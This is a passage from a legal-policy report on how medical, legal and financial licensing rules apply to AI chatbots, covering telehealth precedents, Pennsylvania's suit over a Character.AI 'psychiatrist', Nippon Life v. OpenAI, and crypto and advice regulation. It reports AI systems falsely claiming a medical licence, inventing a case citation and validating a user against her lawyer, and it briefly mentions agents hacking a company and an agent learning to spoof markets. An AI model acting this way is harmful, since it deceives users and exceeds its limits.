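Before chatbots, medical boards had a similar dispute with telehealth firms, which let patients consult doctors by phone or video. The firms called themselves technology companies that connected patients with doctors. Many states forbid ordinary companies to practise medicine, so a separate practice owned by doctors typically provided the care. The boards applied the licensing rules of the state where the patient was, so a doctor in Ohio who treats someone in Texas needs a Texas licence.

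Teladoc, a Dallas company, used doctors with Texas licences, so its dispute with the Texas Medical Board was about how they could treat patients. In 2011 the board wrote to the company that a doctor had to examine patients face to face before prescribing. A state appeals court ruled in December 2014 that the letter was in effect a new rule, which the board had adopted without the required procedure. The board issued an emergency rule in January 2015, a state court suspended it, and the board adopted a permanent version in April (US District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2015). According to K&L Gates' *Federal Court Enjoins Texas Medical Board from Enforcing More Stringent Telemedicine Rules*, the rule required a physical examination by either the remote doctor or a health worker at the patient's location.

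On 29 April Teladoc sued under federal antitrust law. States are normally immune from such suits, but the Supreme Court had just narrowed that immunity in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a case about a dental board that told non-dentists to stop selling teeth whitening. The Court held that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. Most members of the Texas board were doctors, who could compete with Teladoc for patients.

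On 29 May, in *Teladoc, Inc. v. Texas Medical Board* (2015), Judge Robert Pitman of the US District Court for the Western District of Texas blocked the rule until trial. He thought Teladoc was likely to show that the rule broke antitrust law, according to the National Law Review. It was the company's sixth court victory in four years, according to a press release on Business Wire. Mintz (2015) points out that the ruling was narrower than it looked, because the board had chosen not to claim immunity at that stage. The board later claimed immunity in a motion to dismiss, but in December Pitman refused to dismiss the suit, Health Law Advisor reports.

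The board appealed, then dropped the appeal in 2016 after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department supported Teladoc. The Texas legislature settled the matter with a May 2017 statute before any court gave a final ruling on whether the rule was illegal. The statute lets a doctor take on a new patient remotely, by video or by phone with access to the patient's records or images. It holds remote doctors to the same standard of care as other doctors and forbids the board from setting a higher one. Teladoc dropped its suit later that year.

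### Prescribing controlled drugs online

Federal law separately restricts online prescribing of controlled drugs, such as opioids and stimulants. Ryan Haight, a teenager in California, died in 2001 after taking an opioid painkiller he had bought online. A doctor he had never met had prescribed it. In 2008 Congress passed the Ryan Haight Act, which generally requires at least one in-person evaluation before a doctor prescribes a controlled drug over the internet. The Act has exceptions for telemedicine, including one for doctors with a special registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The DEA didn't propose rules for that registration until January 2025, more than five years after a deadline Congress had set.

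Another exception, for public health emergencies, became far more important. The DEA used it in March 2020 to let doctors prescribe controlled drugs to patients they had never met in person. It has extended that permission four times, most recently until 31 December 2026. A permanent rule from January 2025 lets doctors start treating opioid addiction with buprenorphine by phone or video.

The permission still requires a legitimate medical reason for each prescription. In November 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted the founder and the clinical president of Done, a telehealth firm, of conspiring to distribute the stimulant Adderall. Running a technology platform did not shield them from criminal liability for the prescribing practices they set.

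### What telehealth firms won

Telehealth firms won the right to start treating most patients without an in-person examination, though their doctors can prescribe many controlled drugs this way only under temporary extensions. Medical boards kept their power over licences and discipline, and a doctor still needs the permission of the patient's state to practise.

In August 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that requirement against a free-speech challenge in *MacDonald*. Shannon MacDonald, a cancer specialist in Massachusetts, wanted to hold video consultations with a former patient who had moved to New Jersey. The plaintiffs estimated that a New Jersey licence costs $550 and takes about three months to get, or costs $700 and takes some weeks under an agreement among states. Judge Hardiman accepted that MacDonald's advice is speech and that the law regulates its content.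 But the court upheld the law without applying strict scrutiny because it fits a long tradition of licensing medicine. The ruling gives states a better defence of their licensing laws than *Chiles* alone might suggest.

Chatbot developers can borrow the telehealth firms' argument that they only provide technology, but it is weaker for a public chatbot because no doctor answers the user. When a Teladoc patient asked for a diagnosis, a licensed doctor answered, and the board could discipline that doctor. The antitrust argument might be more useful, especially if a board controlled by doctors declared that all advice about symptoms was medicine. It would be much weaker against a ban on false licence numbers, which has little effect on honest competition.

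### Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies

Pennsylvania's suit of 1 May 2026 mainly concerns holding oneself out as a doctor. According to the petition by the Pennsylvania State Board of Medicine, an investigator in Harrisburg searched Character.AI for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told the chatbot that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. It mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess if medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

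The chatbot also claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered as a psychiatrist in the UK. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical licence number. By 17 April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. The petition doesn't include how many of those interactions involved a request for medical help.

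The board claims only that the company is practising medicine unlawfully. Its evidence is stronger for holding out, which means presenting oneself as a medical practitioner, than for practising, because the character offered an assessment but the petition describes no completed diagnosis or prescription. A court could therefore rule for the board without deciding when a chatbot's advice becomes the practice of medicine. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* says the state is also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. The state has set up a 12-member task force on such chatbots, and a form, a hotline and an email address for complaints.

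According to the law firm Dechert, Character Technologies says in its defence that its characters are fictional and intended for role-play, and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. The company argues that a user who knows this can't reasonably claim to have relied on what a character says.

Reliance would matter in a fraud suit, but the board doesn't have to prove harm. The company's better argument is that fiction isn't holding out, just as an actor who plays a surgeon doesn't claim to be one. But users can describe their own symptoms to the chatbot and be offered an assessment, which viewers can't do with a television doctor. The investigator also asked about a licence in his actual home state, and a disclaimer elsewhere on the screen might not make the answer part of a story.

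It is also unclear who made the claim. According to Dechert, a user created Emilie, so the company could argue that the user held the character out as licensed. Federal law protects websites from most liability for what their users post. That protection would apply more clearly to the character's description than to the licence number, because the company's model generated the number during the conversation.

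Character.AI isn't the only service with this problem. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, reports that chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI also gave a reporter false Pennsylvania licence numbers. The reporter asked for the numbers and sometimes had to write the doctor's description first, so the test shows how easily these chatbots produce a false licence number but not how often people come across one by accident.

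No court appears to have ruled on Pennsylvania's claim by early December 2026.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The Illinois case is about practising law. Graciela Dela Torre sued Nippon Life Insurance Company of America in 2022 after it stopped paying her disability benefits. In January 2024 she settled and gave up all further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he replied that this was impossible. According to Nippon Life's complaint, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT, asked whether he was gaslighting her, and received the answer that he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, followed by 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements.

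The judge refused to reopen the case in February 2025, writing that Dela Torre's "second thoughts are not a valid reason" to do so. Dela Torre then added Nippon Life to another lawsuit, in which she filed dozens more documents with ChatGPT's help. One of them cited *Carr v. Gateway*, but no such case exists at the citation it gave. When Nippon Life's lawyers later asked ChatGPT about the case, it gave them a summary.

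Nippon Life says OpenAI interfered with the settlement, helped Dela Torre abuse the court process and practised law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order forbidding OpenAI to practise law in Illinois. The order could matter more to OpenAI than the money, because the company might have to stop ChatGPT from drafting court papers for anyone in the state.

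Nippon Life relies on the Attorney Act rather than on Illinois's Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917. Kalish calls the 1917 statute the obvious fit, since it bars corporations from providing legal services to customers. Leaving it out made room for an argument about whether the Attorney Act, which was written for unlicensed individuals, covers a company's software. The Attorney Act also treats unlicensed practice as contempt of court, so a judge may doubt that an opposing party can collect damages under it.

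In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts likely outputs and cannot practise law, according to *OpenAI* (Mealey's, 2026). RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT "is not a person". OpenAI added that users agree not to substitute ChatGPT's answers for professional advice, and that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do so.

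The argument that ChatGPT isn't a person seems weak against the licensing claim, because OpenAI is a legal person and the statute covers indirect practice. It works better against the interference claim, which requires knowledge and intent. Nippon Life replied that the relevant intent is OpenAI's, and that OpenAI monitored the chats. Nippon Life later pointed to OpenAI's report of an incident in which AI agents hacked into another company. As Kalish notes, OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" and as knowing certain facts, which is hard to reconcile with its account of ChatGPT as a text predictor.

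Self-representation is a better defence, because people have always been free to use form books in court. Kalish answers that the exemption covers only the litigant, so an unlicensed friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law.

Earlier cases on legal software also suggest that a tool can be used to practise law. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that used customers' answers to fill in legal forms, amounted to unlicensed practice. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the Ninth Circuit reached the same conclusion about a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. The website advertised its legal expertise, and its software chose customers' exemptions. If Nippon Life's account is right, ChatGPT went further by choosing the grounds for a motion.

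Within months of the Texas ruling, the state legislature excluded software from the definition of legal practice if it carries a clear disclaimer that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court set the ruling aside. Such a disclaimer can therefore matter much more in Texas than in a state without this exemption.

The article from Stanford Law School favors product liability, arguing that liability for each answer would invite a lawsuit over every conversation. Under product liability, it says, courts would apply a design standard and consider whether OpenAI had built in controls, such as refusals to draw conclusions about a user's own case. That standard would be easier for developers to follow. Product liability may not help Nippon Life, though, because Illinois courts generally don't allow such claims for purely financial loss.

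The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, when Kalish described it, and no ruling on the licensing claim appears to have followed.

### State laws on AI in licensed professions

Legislatures have started to deal with chatbots directly, so courts don't have to stretch the old definitions. The seven state bans on AI therapy chatbots that Ruder lists differ in what they forbid. The table compares two of them with a California law and a New York bill.

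| Measure | What it restricts | Penalty or enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada AB 406 (2025) | Claims that an AI system can provide mental healthcare, and therapists' use of AI to treat patients directly | Up to $15,000 per violation |
| Illinois HB 1806 (2025) | Therapy by anyone except a licensed professional, including through AI | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| California AB 489 (2025) | Words and design features that falsely suggest a healthcare licence | Healthcare licensing boards |
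| New York S7263A (bill) | Chatbots acting as licensed professionals | Up to $15,000 per day, enforced by the attorney general |

California's law deals only with false claims to a licence, so nobody has to decide what counts as therapy. Illinois's law restricts the therapy itself, but it lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work. It also exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and makers of wellness chatbots will probably try to use that exemption.

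New York's bill takes the opposite approach to Texas's exemption for legal software. Dechert explains that chatbot operators could not escape liability by telling users they are talking to a machine. The state Senate passed the bill on 26 May 2026 and sent it to the Assembly, after removing a provision that would have let users sue.

Utah has been more willing to let software do licensed work. In January 2026 it let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each renewal. The pilot excluded controlled drugs, and doctors had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Renewing a prescription is much easier than diagnosing a new patient, so even good results would not show that AI can safely do a doctor's whole job. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs if the state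 authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved the system.

Since 2020, Utah's Supreme Court has run a supervised programme in which approved firms can offer legal help through software or people who aren't lawyers. Some courts provide chatbots themselves. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) describes one that guides users through procedures in a federal court in New York, and another that Alaska's courts developed with LawDroid, a technology company.

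### Consumer protection and access to advice

Licensing laws are supposed to protect people from advice they can't judge for themselves. In a recent lawsuit, a Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Legal mistakes can be expensive too. Pierga reports that a Missouri appeals court ordered a litigant without a lawyer to pay $10,000 over a frivolous appeal that cited invented cases.

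A licensed lawyer also provides protections, such as confidentiality, that a chatbot does not. Stanford Law School describes two rulings from 10 February 2026. A New York judge held that lawyer-client privilege did not protect a criminal defendant's exchanges with the consumer version of Claude, so prosecutors could use them. A Michigan judge protected a plaintiff's ChatGPT materials, but only because she was representing herself and had prepared them for her own case. Someone who pastes a lawyer's letter into a chatbot, as Dela Torre did, may not realise that the other side could obtain the conversation.

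Many people who ask a chatbot for legal advice have no lawyer. People without lawyers brought half of the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025, according to Pierga. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of their filings. Some of those filings waste the time of judges and opponents. Others may come from people with good claims who would otherwise have given up. The studies measured how often people use AI, so they can't show which kind of filing is more common.

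Licensing also protects the people who already have licences. Kalish writes that in the mid-1800s many states let almost anyone practise law. Early restrictions were meant to protect litigants from incompetent representatives. Lawyers later faced competition from corporations that did legal work, and the 1917 Illinois statute dates from that period. The North Carolina dentists' campaign against teeth whitening is a more recent reason to be suspicious when a profession defines its own boundaries.

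A ban on false claims to hold a licence is also easier to justify as policy than a ban on advice, because it doesn't deprive users of useful information. A ban on advice would prevent some bad decisions, but it would most hurt people who can't afford a professional. States could reduce that harm by allowing general advice while requiring a licensed person to review high-stakes work, such as a new prescription or a treatment plan.

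Regulators can also use consumer protection law. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC had to decide only whether the advertising was deceptive, not whether DoNotPay was practising law. This approach does not cover a chatbot that gives dangerous advice if its maker has promised nothing, so injured users would have to rely on negligence or product liability.

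### Applying the tests to the sample assistant

The sample assistant doesn't normally claim to hold a licence, so explaining what a drug does or how small claims courts work would probably not break a licensing law. The risk increases when it advises users on their own situations. If a user in Illinois uploads a settlement and the assistant drafts a motion to overturn it, drafting the motion fits the state's definition of legal practice. In Texas, the same work might fall within the software exemption, provided the developer displays a clear disclaimer.

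If a user asked the assistant to play a psychiatrist and it gave a Pennsylvania licence number, the state could bring much the same case as it has against Character Technologies. The developer would have a somewhat better defence if the user had plainly asked for fiction. The safest design would let the assistant play the role but make it drop the role whenever someone asks about its real qualifications. A disclaimer at the bottom of the screen would be cheaper but less reliable, and it would be no defence under New York's bill.

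The hospital's triage tool has fewer licensing problems because licensed staff use it and remain responsible for patients. That would change if the hospital let it discharge patients on its own. The developer could sell law firms access to the assistant on similar terms, since lawyers' ethical rules already require them to review AI output before relying on it. For the assistant to renew prescriptions by itself, the developer would need a state to grant an exception, as Utah did. The exception would apply only in that state, so a patient who moved to New Jersey would be under New Jersey's rules.

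In the EU, member states set most of these rules. In 2021 Germany's highest civil court held that a program that generated contracts from a customer's answers did not provide a legal service, because it used standard text and did not examine an individual case. Under that test, the sample assistant would be more likely to count as providing a legal service, because it can read a user's contract and comment on the dispute.

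## Financial instruments and financial advice

In US financial law, a product's category often determines which of two federal agencies regulates it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities, such as shares and bonds. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat or oil. A firm that offers a security to the public must register the offer and publish detailed information about its business, unless an exemption applies. A firm that sells a commodity for immediate delivery has no such duty. The CFTC can punish fraud in those sales but has no general power to license the sellers.

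Crypto tokens are units recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The tokens could fit either agency's statute, and the agencies, courts and issuers have argued about them since 2017.

### The *Howey* test

The statutory list of securities includes "investment contract" but doesn't define the term, so the Supreme Court defined it in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946). The Howey company sold strips of a Florida citrus grove, usually with a contract under which a related company tended the trees and paid the buyers a share of the profits. The Court held that these were investment contracts and not just sales of land.

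The test for an investment contract has four parts, all of which must be present: someone invests money, in a common enterprise, expecting profits, from the efforts of others. SEC and CFTC's joint interpretation, *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), lists three parts because it combines the last two. Courts have found investment contracts in sales of beavers, chinchillas and Scotch whisky, but securities law generally doesn't apply to things people buy to use.

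Suppose a company sells tokens to pay for a file-storage network that it hasn't built yet.

| Part of the test | Facts that satisfy it | Facts that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Investment of money | Buyers pay in dollars or in another token | The company gives the tokens away |
| Common enterprise | The company pools the payments, so buyers gain or lose together | Nobody pools the money or shares the risk |
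| Expectation of profit | The company tells buyers that the tokens will rise in value | Buyers want the tokens to pay for storage |
| Efforts of others | The company's engineers still have to build the network | The network already runs without the company |

### From The DAO to Ripple

The SEC first set out how the test applies to tokens in a July 2017 report on The DAO, an investment fund that existed mainly as a program. The DAO had sold tokens in 2016 for about $150 million worth of Ether, another crypto asset. Token holders could vote on which projects to fund and would share any profits, but an attacker drained about a third of the Ether before the fund had backed any project. The SEC concluded that the tokens were securities. Ether counted as money, and the votes gave holders little real control because people chosen by the founders decided which proposals reached a vote. The SEC brought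 no charges, but it used the report to warn other issuers that their tokens could also be securities.

In June 2018, William Hinman, who headed the SEC division that reviews companies' disclosures, said in a speech that current sales of Ether were not securities transactions. He reasoned that buyers of a token may no longer depend on a promoter's efforts once the token's network is "sufficiently decentralized". Hinman was speaking for himself, so the speech was not legally binding. It gave issuers decentralization as a goal but no way to measure whether they had reached it.

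In December 2020 the SEC sued Ripple Labs, the company behind a token called XRP, for selling unregistered securities. Judge Analisa Torres of the federal trial court in Manhattan ruled in July 2023 that XRP is not itself an investment contract. Reed Smith notes that she compared it to gold, silver and sugar, which people can also sell as part of an investment scheme. She therefore looked at each kind of sale separately:

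- Sales to institutions, which brought in $728 million, were investment contracts. The buyers knew that Ripple would use their money to increase XRP's value, and some had accepted limits on resale, which would make little sense for someone who wanted a currency to spend.
- Sales on exchanges were not. Steptoe explains that these buyers did not even know whether their money was going to Ripple.
- XRP that Ripple gave to employees and others was not, because the recipients had invested no money.

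Patterson Belknap's *SEC v. Ripple Labs* points out that the ruling protected institutions but not the less sophisticated buyers on exchanges. That result is odd for a statute meant to protect investors, although it follows from asking what each buyer could reasonably expect from the seller. Later that month, in a case against another issuer, Terraform Labs, Judge Jed Rakoff in the same courthouse refused to distinguish between buyers this way. By August 2024, several judges had reached conclusions that sometimes contradicted Torres's, according to Fortune (2024).

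No appeals court settled the disagreement in Ripple's case, because both sides dropped their appeals in August 2025. Torres had fined the company about $125 million and ordered it not to commit further violations. PYMNTS's *Ripple and SEC End Legal Battle by Dropping Appeals* reports that after a change of administration, the SEC agreed with Ripple to cut the fine to $50 million if she lifted the order, but she refused.

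### The joint interpretation

For years the CFTC treated bitcoin and Ether as commodities while the SEC treated many newly issued tokens as securities (Kirui, 2026, *SEC and CFTC Finally Align on Crypto*). In March 2026 the two agencies signed an agreement meant to end their "turf war mentality" (quoted by Proskauer). Later that month they issued a joint interpretation that sorts crypto assets into five categories.

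| Category | What it is | Example | Is it a security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital commodity | A token whose value comes from a working network and from supply and demand | Bitcoin, Ether, XRP | No |
| Digital collectible | Something to collect or enjoy, including "meme coins" based on internet jokes | CryptoPunks | No, though a share in one might be |
| Digital tool | A ticket, membership, badge or similar | An Ethereum domain name | No |
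| Stablecoin | A token designed to keep a steady value | A token worth one dollar | It depends on the token and its issuer |
| Digital security | A conventional security recorded on a blockchain | A tokenised share | Yes |

A token in one of the first three categories can still be sold as part of an investment contract. According to the SEC and CFTC, this happens when the issuer attracts buyers by promising essential managerial work that the buyers would reasonably expect to profit from. The promise must come from the issuer or someone it has authorised, and must reach buyers by the time of the sale. A plan with milestones, named staff and funding probably creates such an expectation, while a vague promise probably doesn't.

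Under this approach, an issuer with a serious business plan may have to register, while one with only a slogan may not. The agencies argue that nobody can reasonably rely on a slogan, but people who buy tokens because of one may be the ones who most need the disclosures. The CFTC could still pursue the seller for fraud.

An investment contract can also end. Once an issuer has kept its promises, or has announced widely and clearly that it will not keep them, the token can trade outside securities law. The issuer remains liable for earlier violations, including any misleading statements it made to sell the token.

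After *Loper Bright* the interpretation doesn't bind courts, and a future SEC could withdraw it. In August 2026 the SEC proposed a more durable measure, *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026), which would exempt offerings of up to $5 million over four years and, separately, up to $75 million a year. Under its safe harbour, an issuer could take a token out of the investment-contract category by certifying that it had finished or permanently stopped the work it promised. Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026) explains that the proposal would also preempt state registration requirements. Congress has expressly empowered the SEC to grant exemptions, so a court would probably accept the exemptions more readily than an interpretation alone. Sullivan & Cromwell observes that *Howey* would still govern because the proposal doesn't define "investment contract".

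The CFTC lacks general power over token markets, and only Congress can grant it. The Clarity Act, a version of which passed the House in 2025, would have divided crypto between the SEC and the CFTC, with the CFTC getting most of the control. On 15 September 2026 it got 49 of the 60 Senate votes it needed to advance, with 50 against. All the Democrats and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*. One Democratic objection was that companies could present interests resembling shares as tokens. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a supporter, says the bill covers anything "economically or functionally equivalent to a security".

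The CLARITY Act lapses on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, thinks it is unlikely to pass before then and reports that House Democrats are discussing a broader bill of their own.

### How issuers adapted

Token issuers began by changing how they described their tokens, which was the easiest thing to change. In 2017 Munchee, a restaurant review app, called its tokens "utility" tokens for use in the app and said that selling them posed little risk under securities law. It also promoted them as likely to rise in price. The SEC intervened, and the company returned buyers' money.

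Some issuers instead sold wealthy investors a right to receive tokens later. They admitted that this right was a security but argued that the tokens would be a currency by the time they were delivered. Telegram, a messaging company, raised $1.7 billion this way in 2018. In 2020 a federal judge in New York treated the original sale and the expected resale to the public as one scheme, and blocked delivery of the tokens. Telegram agreed to return more than $1.2 billion to investors and pay a penalty of $18.5 million.

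Issuers can also give tokens away in an airdrop. Under the joint interpretation, an airdrop involves no investment of money if recipients give nothing in exchange. Whether a reward qualifies depends on timing, which an issuer can easily control. An issuer can reward people who tested its network last year, but the airdrop isn't protected if the issuer offered the reward in advance to attract testers.

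The industry also tried to change the law. Coinbase, a large crypto exchange, petitioned the SEC in 2022 for rules written for digital assets. Critics quoted in NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) say companies favoured the CFTC, a far smaller agency, to avoid scrutiny. Executives deny this, and Coinbase's vice chair called the lack of clear oversight "an abomination". Both accounts could be true, since a company can want clear rules and also prefer the agency likely to write easier ones.

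### What the dispute cost

Buyers on exchanges did not get the disclosures that a registered offering requires. Ripple and its executives took in more than $1 billion from such sales, according to ArentFox Schiff's *SDNY’s Ripple Decision Could Have a Rippling Effect on SEC Enforcement Actions*. The SEC's enforcement efforts also hurt some of the people it was trying to protect. Coinbase suspended XRP trading in January 2021, soon after the SEC sued Ripple, and did not resume it until July 2023, so American holders had fewer places to sell. It is hard to say how much money registration would have saved buyers. According to Fenwick, the judge refused to make Ripple give up its profits because the SEC had not proved that investors were harmed.

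Some issuers moved transactions offshore, which Dechert says reduced the options and protections available to US investors. Others closed, including LBRY, a video-sharing company that lost to the SEC in 2022 and shut down the next year. In March 2026 the SEC and CFTC listed its token, LBRY Credits, as a digital commodity. The listing is strictly compatible with the SEC's win, because LBRY could have sold a commodity through an investment contract, but the distinction came too late to help the company plan its sales.

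### AI as an adviser

Whether something is a security also affects who may advise people about it. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. Larger advisers generally register with the SEC and smaller ones with a state. If an AI model produces the advice, any registration would be in the name of the company that runs it, not the model. Advisers owe clients a fiduciary duty, so they must act in the client's interest and disclose conflicts.

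The Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". The Supreme Court interpreted this exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe had been a registered adviser until he was convicted of several offences, including misappropriating a client's money. The SEC revoked his firm's registration and then tried to stop him from publishing investment newsletters. The Court ruled for Lowe because his newsletters gave every subscriber the same impersonal commentary and were meant to appear on a regular schedule. Three justices considered him an adviser but concluded that the First Amendment protected the newsletters.

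A chatbot that writes the same market summary for everyone each morning resembles Lowe's newsletter. One that asks about a user's age, savings and debts before recommending a fund differs because its advice is personal and it answers on demand instead of on a schedule. The Court was concerned with the communication each subscriber received, and this chatbot's users receive different ones, even though the developer offers everyone the same software.

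For futures, the comparable category is a commodity trading adviser. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a company sold a program called Recurrence that tracked currency futures and told users when to buy and sell. The company advised customers to follow every signal without second-guessing it. The federal appeals court in New York held that the company had to register. It also rejected a free-speech defence, because the program was meant to work "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". The court considered it irrelevant that a person carried out the instructions instead of a computer chip.

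*Vartuli* probably applies to an AI service that sends bare trading signals, but less clearly to a chatbot that gives reasons on both sides and leaves the user to decide. But users may follow a fluent explanation as mechanically as a bare signal, and the company's marketing was an important part of the case against it in *Vartuli*. The CFTC has since exempted advisers who neither tailor their advice to a client's circumstances nor control a client's account. Personalisation therefore matters under both agencies' rules.

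Automated advisers such as Betterment and Wealthfront have operated under these rules for more than a decade. They ask customers about their goals and tolerance for risk, and software invests the money. These firms registered as investment advisers, and in 2017 SEC staff confirmed that they owe the same duties as human advisers. Most disputes have been about whether firms were honest with customers. In 2022 three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million over an automated service for which they had promised to charge no advisory fee. The service kept part of customers' money in cash, from which Schwab earned interest, and the SEC alleged that the companies had not properly disclosed the likely cost to customers.

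In July 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter rule for what it called predictive data analytics. Brokers and advisers would have had to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest when their technology put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's, such as by nudging people to trade more often. Disclosing the conflicts would not have been enough. The definition of covered technology was so broad that critics said it could include an ordinary spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule would have done little about general chatbots, because it applied only to firms already registered as brokers or advisers.

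### AI as a trader

Someone who runs an AI agent on their own brokerage account is trading for themselves and generally needs no licence. A company that operates an agent for customers and charges for deciding what to buy is probably an investment adviser with discretion over their accounts. If it also carries out the orders and earns a commission on each, it probably has to register as a broker.

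Existing rules hold the firm that connects trading software to the market responsible for the software's faults. In August 2012 Knight Capital, a large broker, installed new code incorrectly and sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million for violating a rule that requires brokers with market access to have adequate risk controls. The SEC did not have to classify the software, and the same rule would apply if a language model sent the orders.

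Manipulation is harder to deal with because it usually requires intent. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the federal ban on "spoofing" (placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders), used software, and prosecutors could rely on the programmer's testimony about what Coscia had asked for. If an agent learned a similar tactic while pursuing profit, there might be no such request. Prosecutors could still look at whether the operator saw the pattern and let it continue, but an operator who never checked would be difficult to convict. A duty to monitor trading agents would address this more directly than a new legal category for them.

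### AI as the thing traded

Tokens linked to AI agents fit the crypto categories fairly well. In late 2024 a chatbot called Truth Terminal began promoting a token that someone else had created based on an internet joke, and the token's total market value passed $1 billion within weeks. Under the joint interpretation, the token looks like a meme coin. Promotion by a third party does not turn a token into an investment contract unless the issuer authorised the promotion or colluded in it.

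If a token gave holders a share of an AI agent's trading profits, its issuer might argue that it fails the *Howey* test for a security because the agent works alone, so the profits don't come from anyone's "efforts". This argument is weak if the issuer chose the model, supplies its computing power and promises to improve it. Even if the agent needed no further human help, the token would not qualify as a digital commodity, because the SEC and CFTC exclude tokens that carry rights to a business's future income or profits. A court might still have to decide whether the "others" in *Howey* must be people. The Supreme Court designed the test to cover new schemes, so a judge would probably be reluctant to let an issuer avoid it by replacing a human manager with an AI agent.

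Cloud companies rent out AI chips by the hour, and since 2025 start-ups including Silicon Data and Ornn have published indices of rental prices, which traders can use to settle derivatives. A developer worried about rising costs could buy a contract that pays out when the index goes up. The CFTC would have authority over this contract because its statute defines a commodity to include services and rights as well as goods, with exceptions for onions and cinema box-office receipts. But an agreement to rent chips next year and use them would normally be a commercial contract outside the CFTC's derivatives rules.

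Computing power can also be sold as a security. If a company sold people individual chips in its data centre, ran the chips for them and paid them a share of the rent, the arrangement would closely resemble the citrus grove sales in Howey. In 2024 a federal judge in Utah let the SEC pursue a similar theory against sellers of crypto-mining machines.

The financial-instrument label fits these contracts and tokens much better than it fits AI models. A hospital buys access to a model to use it, not to profit from the developer's efforts. Shares in the developer are securities, so the SEC can police what the company tells investors about its models. The CFTC's authority over a derivative based on computing power does not extend to what anyone trains on the chips. Neither agency could use these powers to require a safety test before a model is released.

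### Applying the tests to the sample assistant

Suppose a 62-year-old subscriber tells the sample assistant about her pension and asks what to do with her savings. Which regulator governs the assistant depends on what she asks about and what the assistant then does.

| What the assistant does | Likely category | Who has power in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how bonds work | None | No financial regulator |
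| Tells her to sell a particular share | Arguably investment advice | SEC or a state |
| Tells her to buy bitcoin directly | Probably neither agency's kind of advice | Consumer protection authorities, for deception |
| Tells her to buy shares in a bitcoin fund | Arguably investment advice | SEC or a state |
| Recommends bitcoin futures to suit her finances | Arguably commodity trading advice | CFTC |
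| Manages her share portfolio for a fee | Investment advice with discretion | SEC or a state |

An AI system that suggests buying bitcoin would expose a user to nearly the same risk as one that suggests buying shares in a bitcoin fund, but only the fund's shares are securities. A rule designed around the user's need for sound advice would probably treat both suggestions alike.

The developer would argue that it is not in the advice business because it sells a general assistant and promises no investment results. SEC staff have long considered whether a firm presents itself as an adviser, charges specifically for advice, or gives specific recommendations more than rarely. The sample assistant does neither of the first two, but with tens of millions of users it could easily give specific recommendations every day. The subscription fee might count as compensation even though it also pays for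 help with cooking and homework. A court could reasonably rule either way, and the developer would also have a free-speech argument based on *Chiles* and the three justices in *Lowe*. The developer's position would be much weaker if it advertised the assistant as a financial planner.

A bank that builds the model into its own advice service is easier to classify. The Advisers Act mostly excludes banks because banking regulators supervise them, but a separate advisory company in the same group would normally register as an investment adviser. In both cases, the financial firm is responsible to its customers for the advice, and regulators may oversee the developer as a critical technology supplier.

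In the EU, a firm generally needs authorisation to give personal recommendations about financial instruments, meaning recommendations that take the client's circumstances into account. The assistant's advice to the subscriber could meet that definition, though a regulator would also have to show that the developer provides such advice as a regular business. A separate EU law covers advice about crypto-assets that are not financial instruments, so advice about buying bitcoin directly could still be regulated even though bitcoin isn't a security.

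## How firms influence the category they are given

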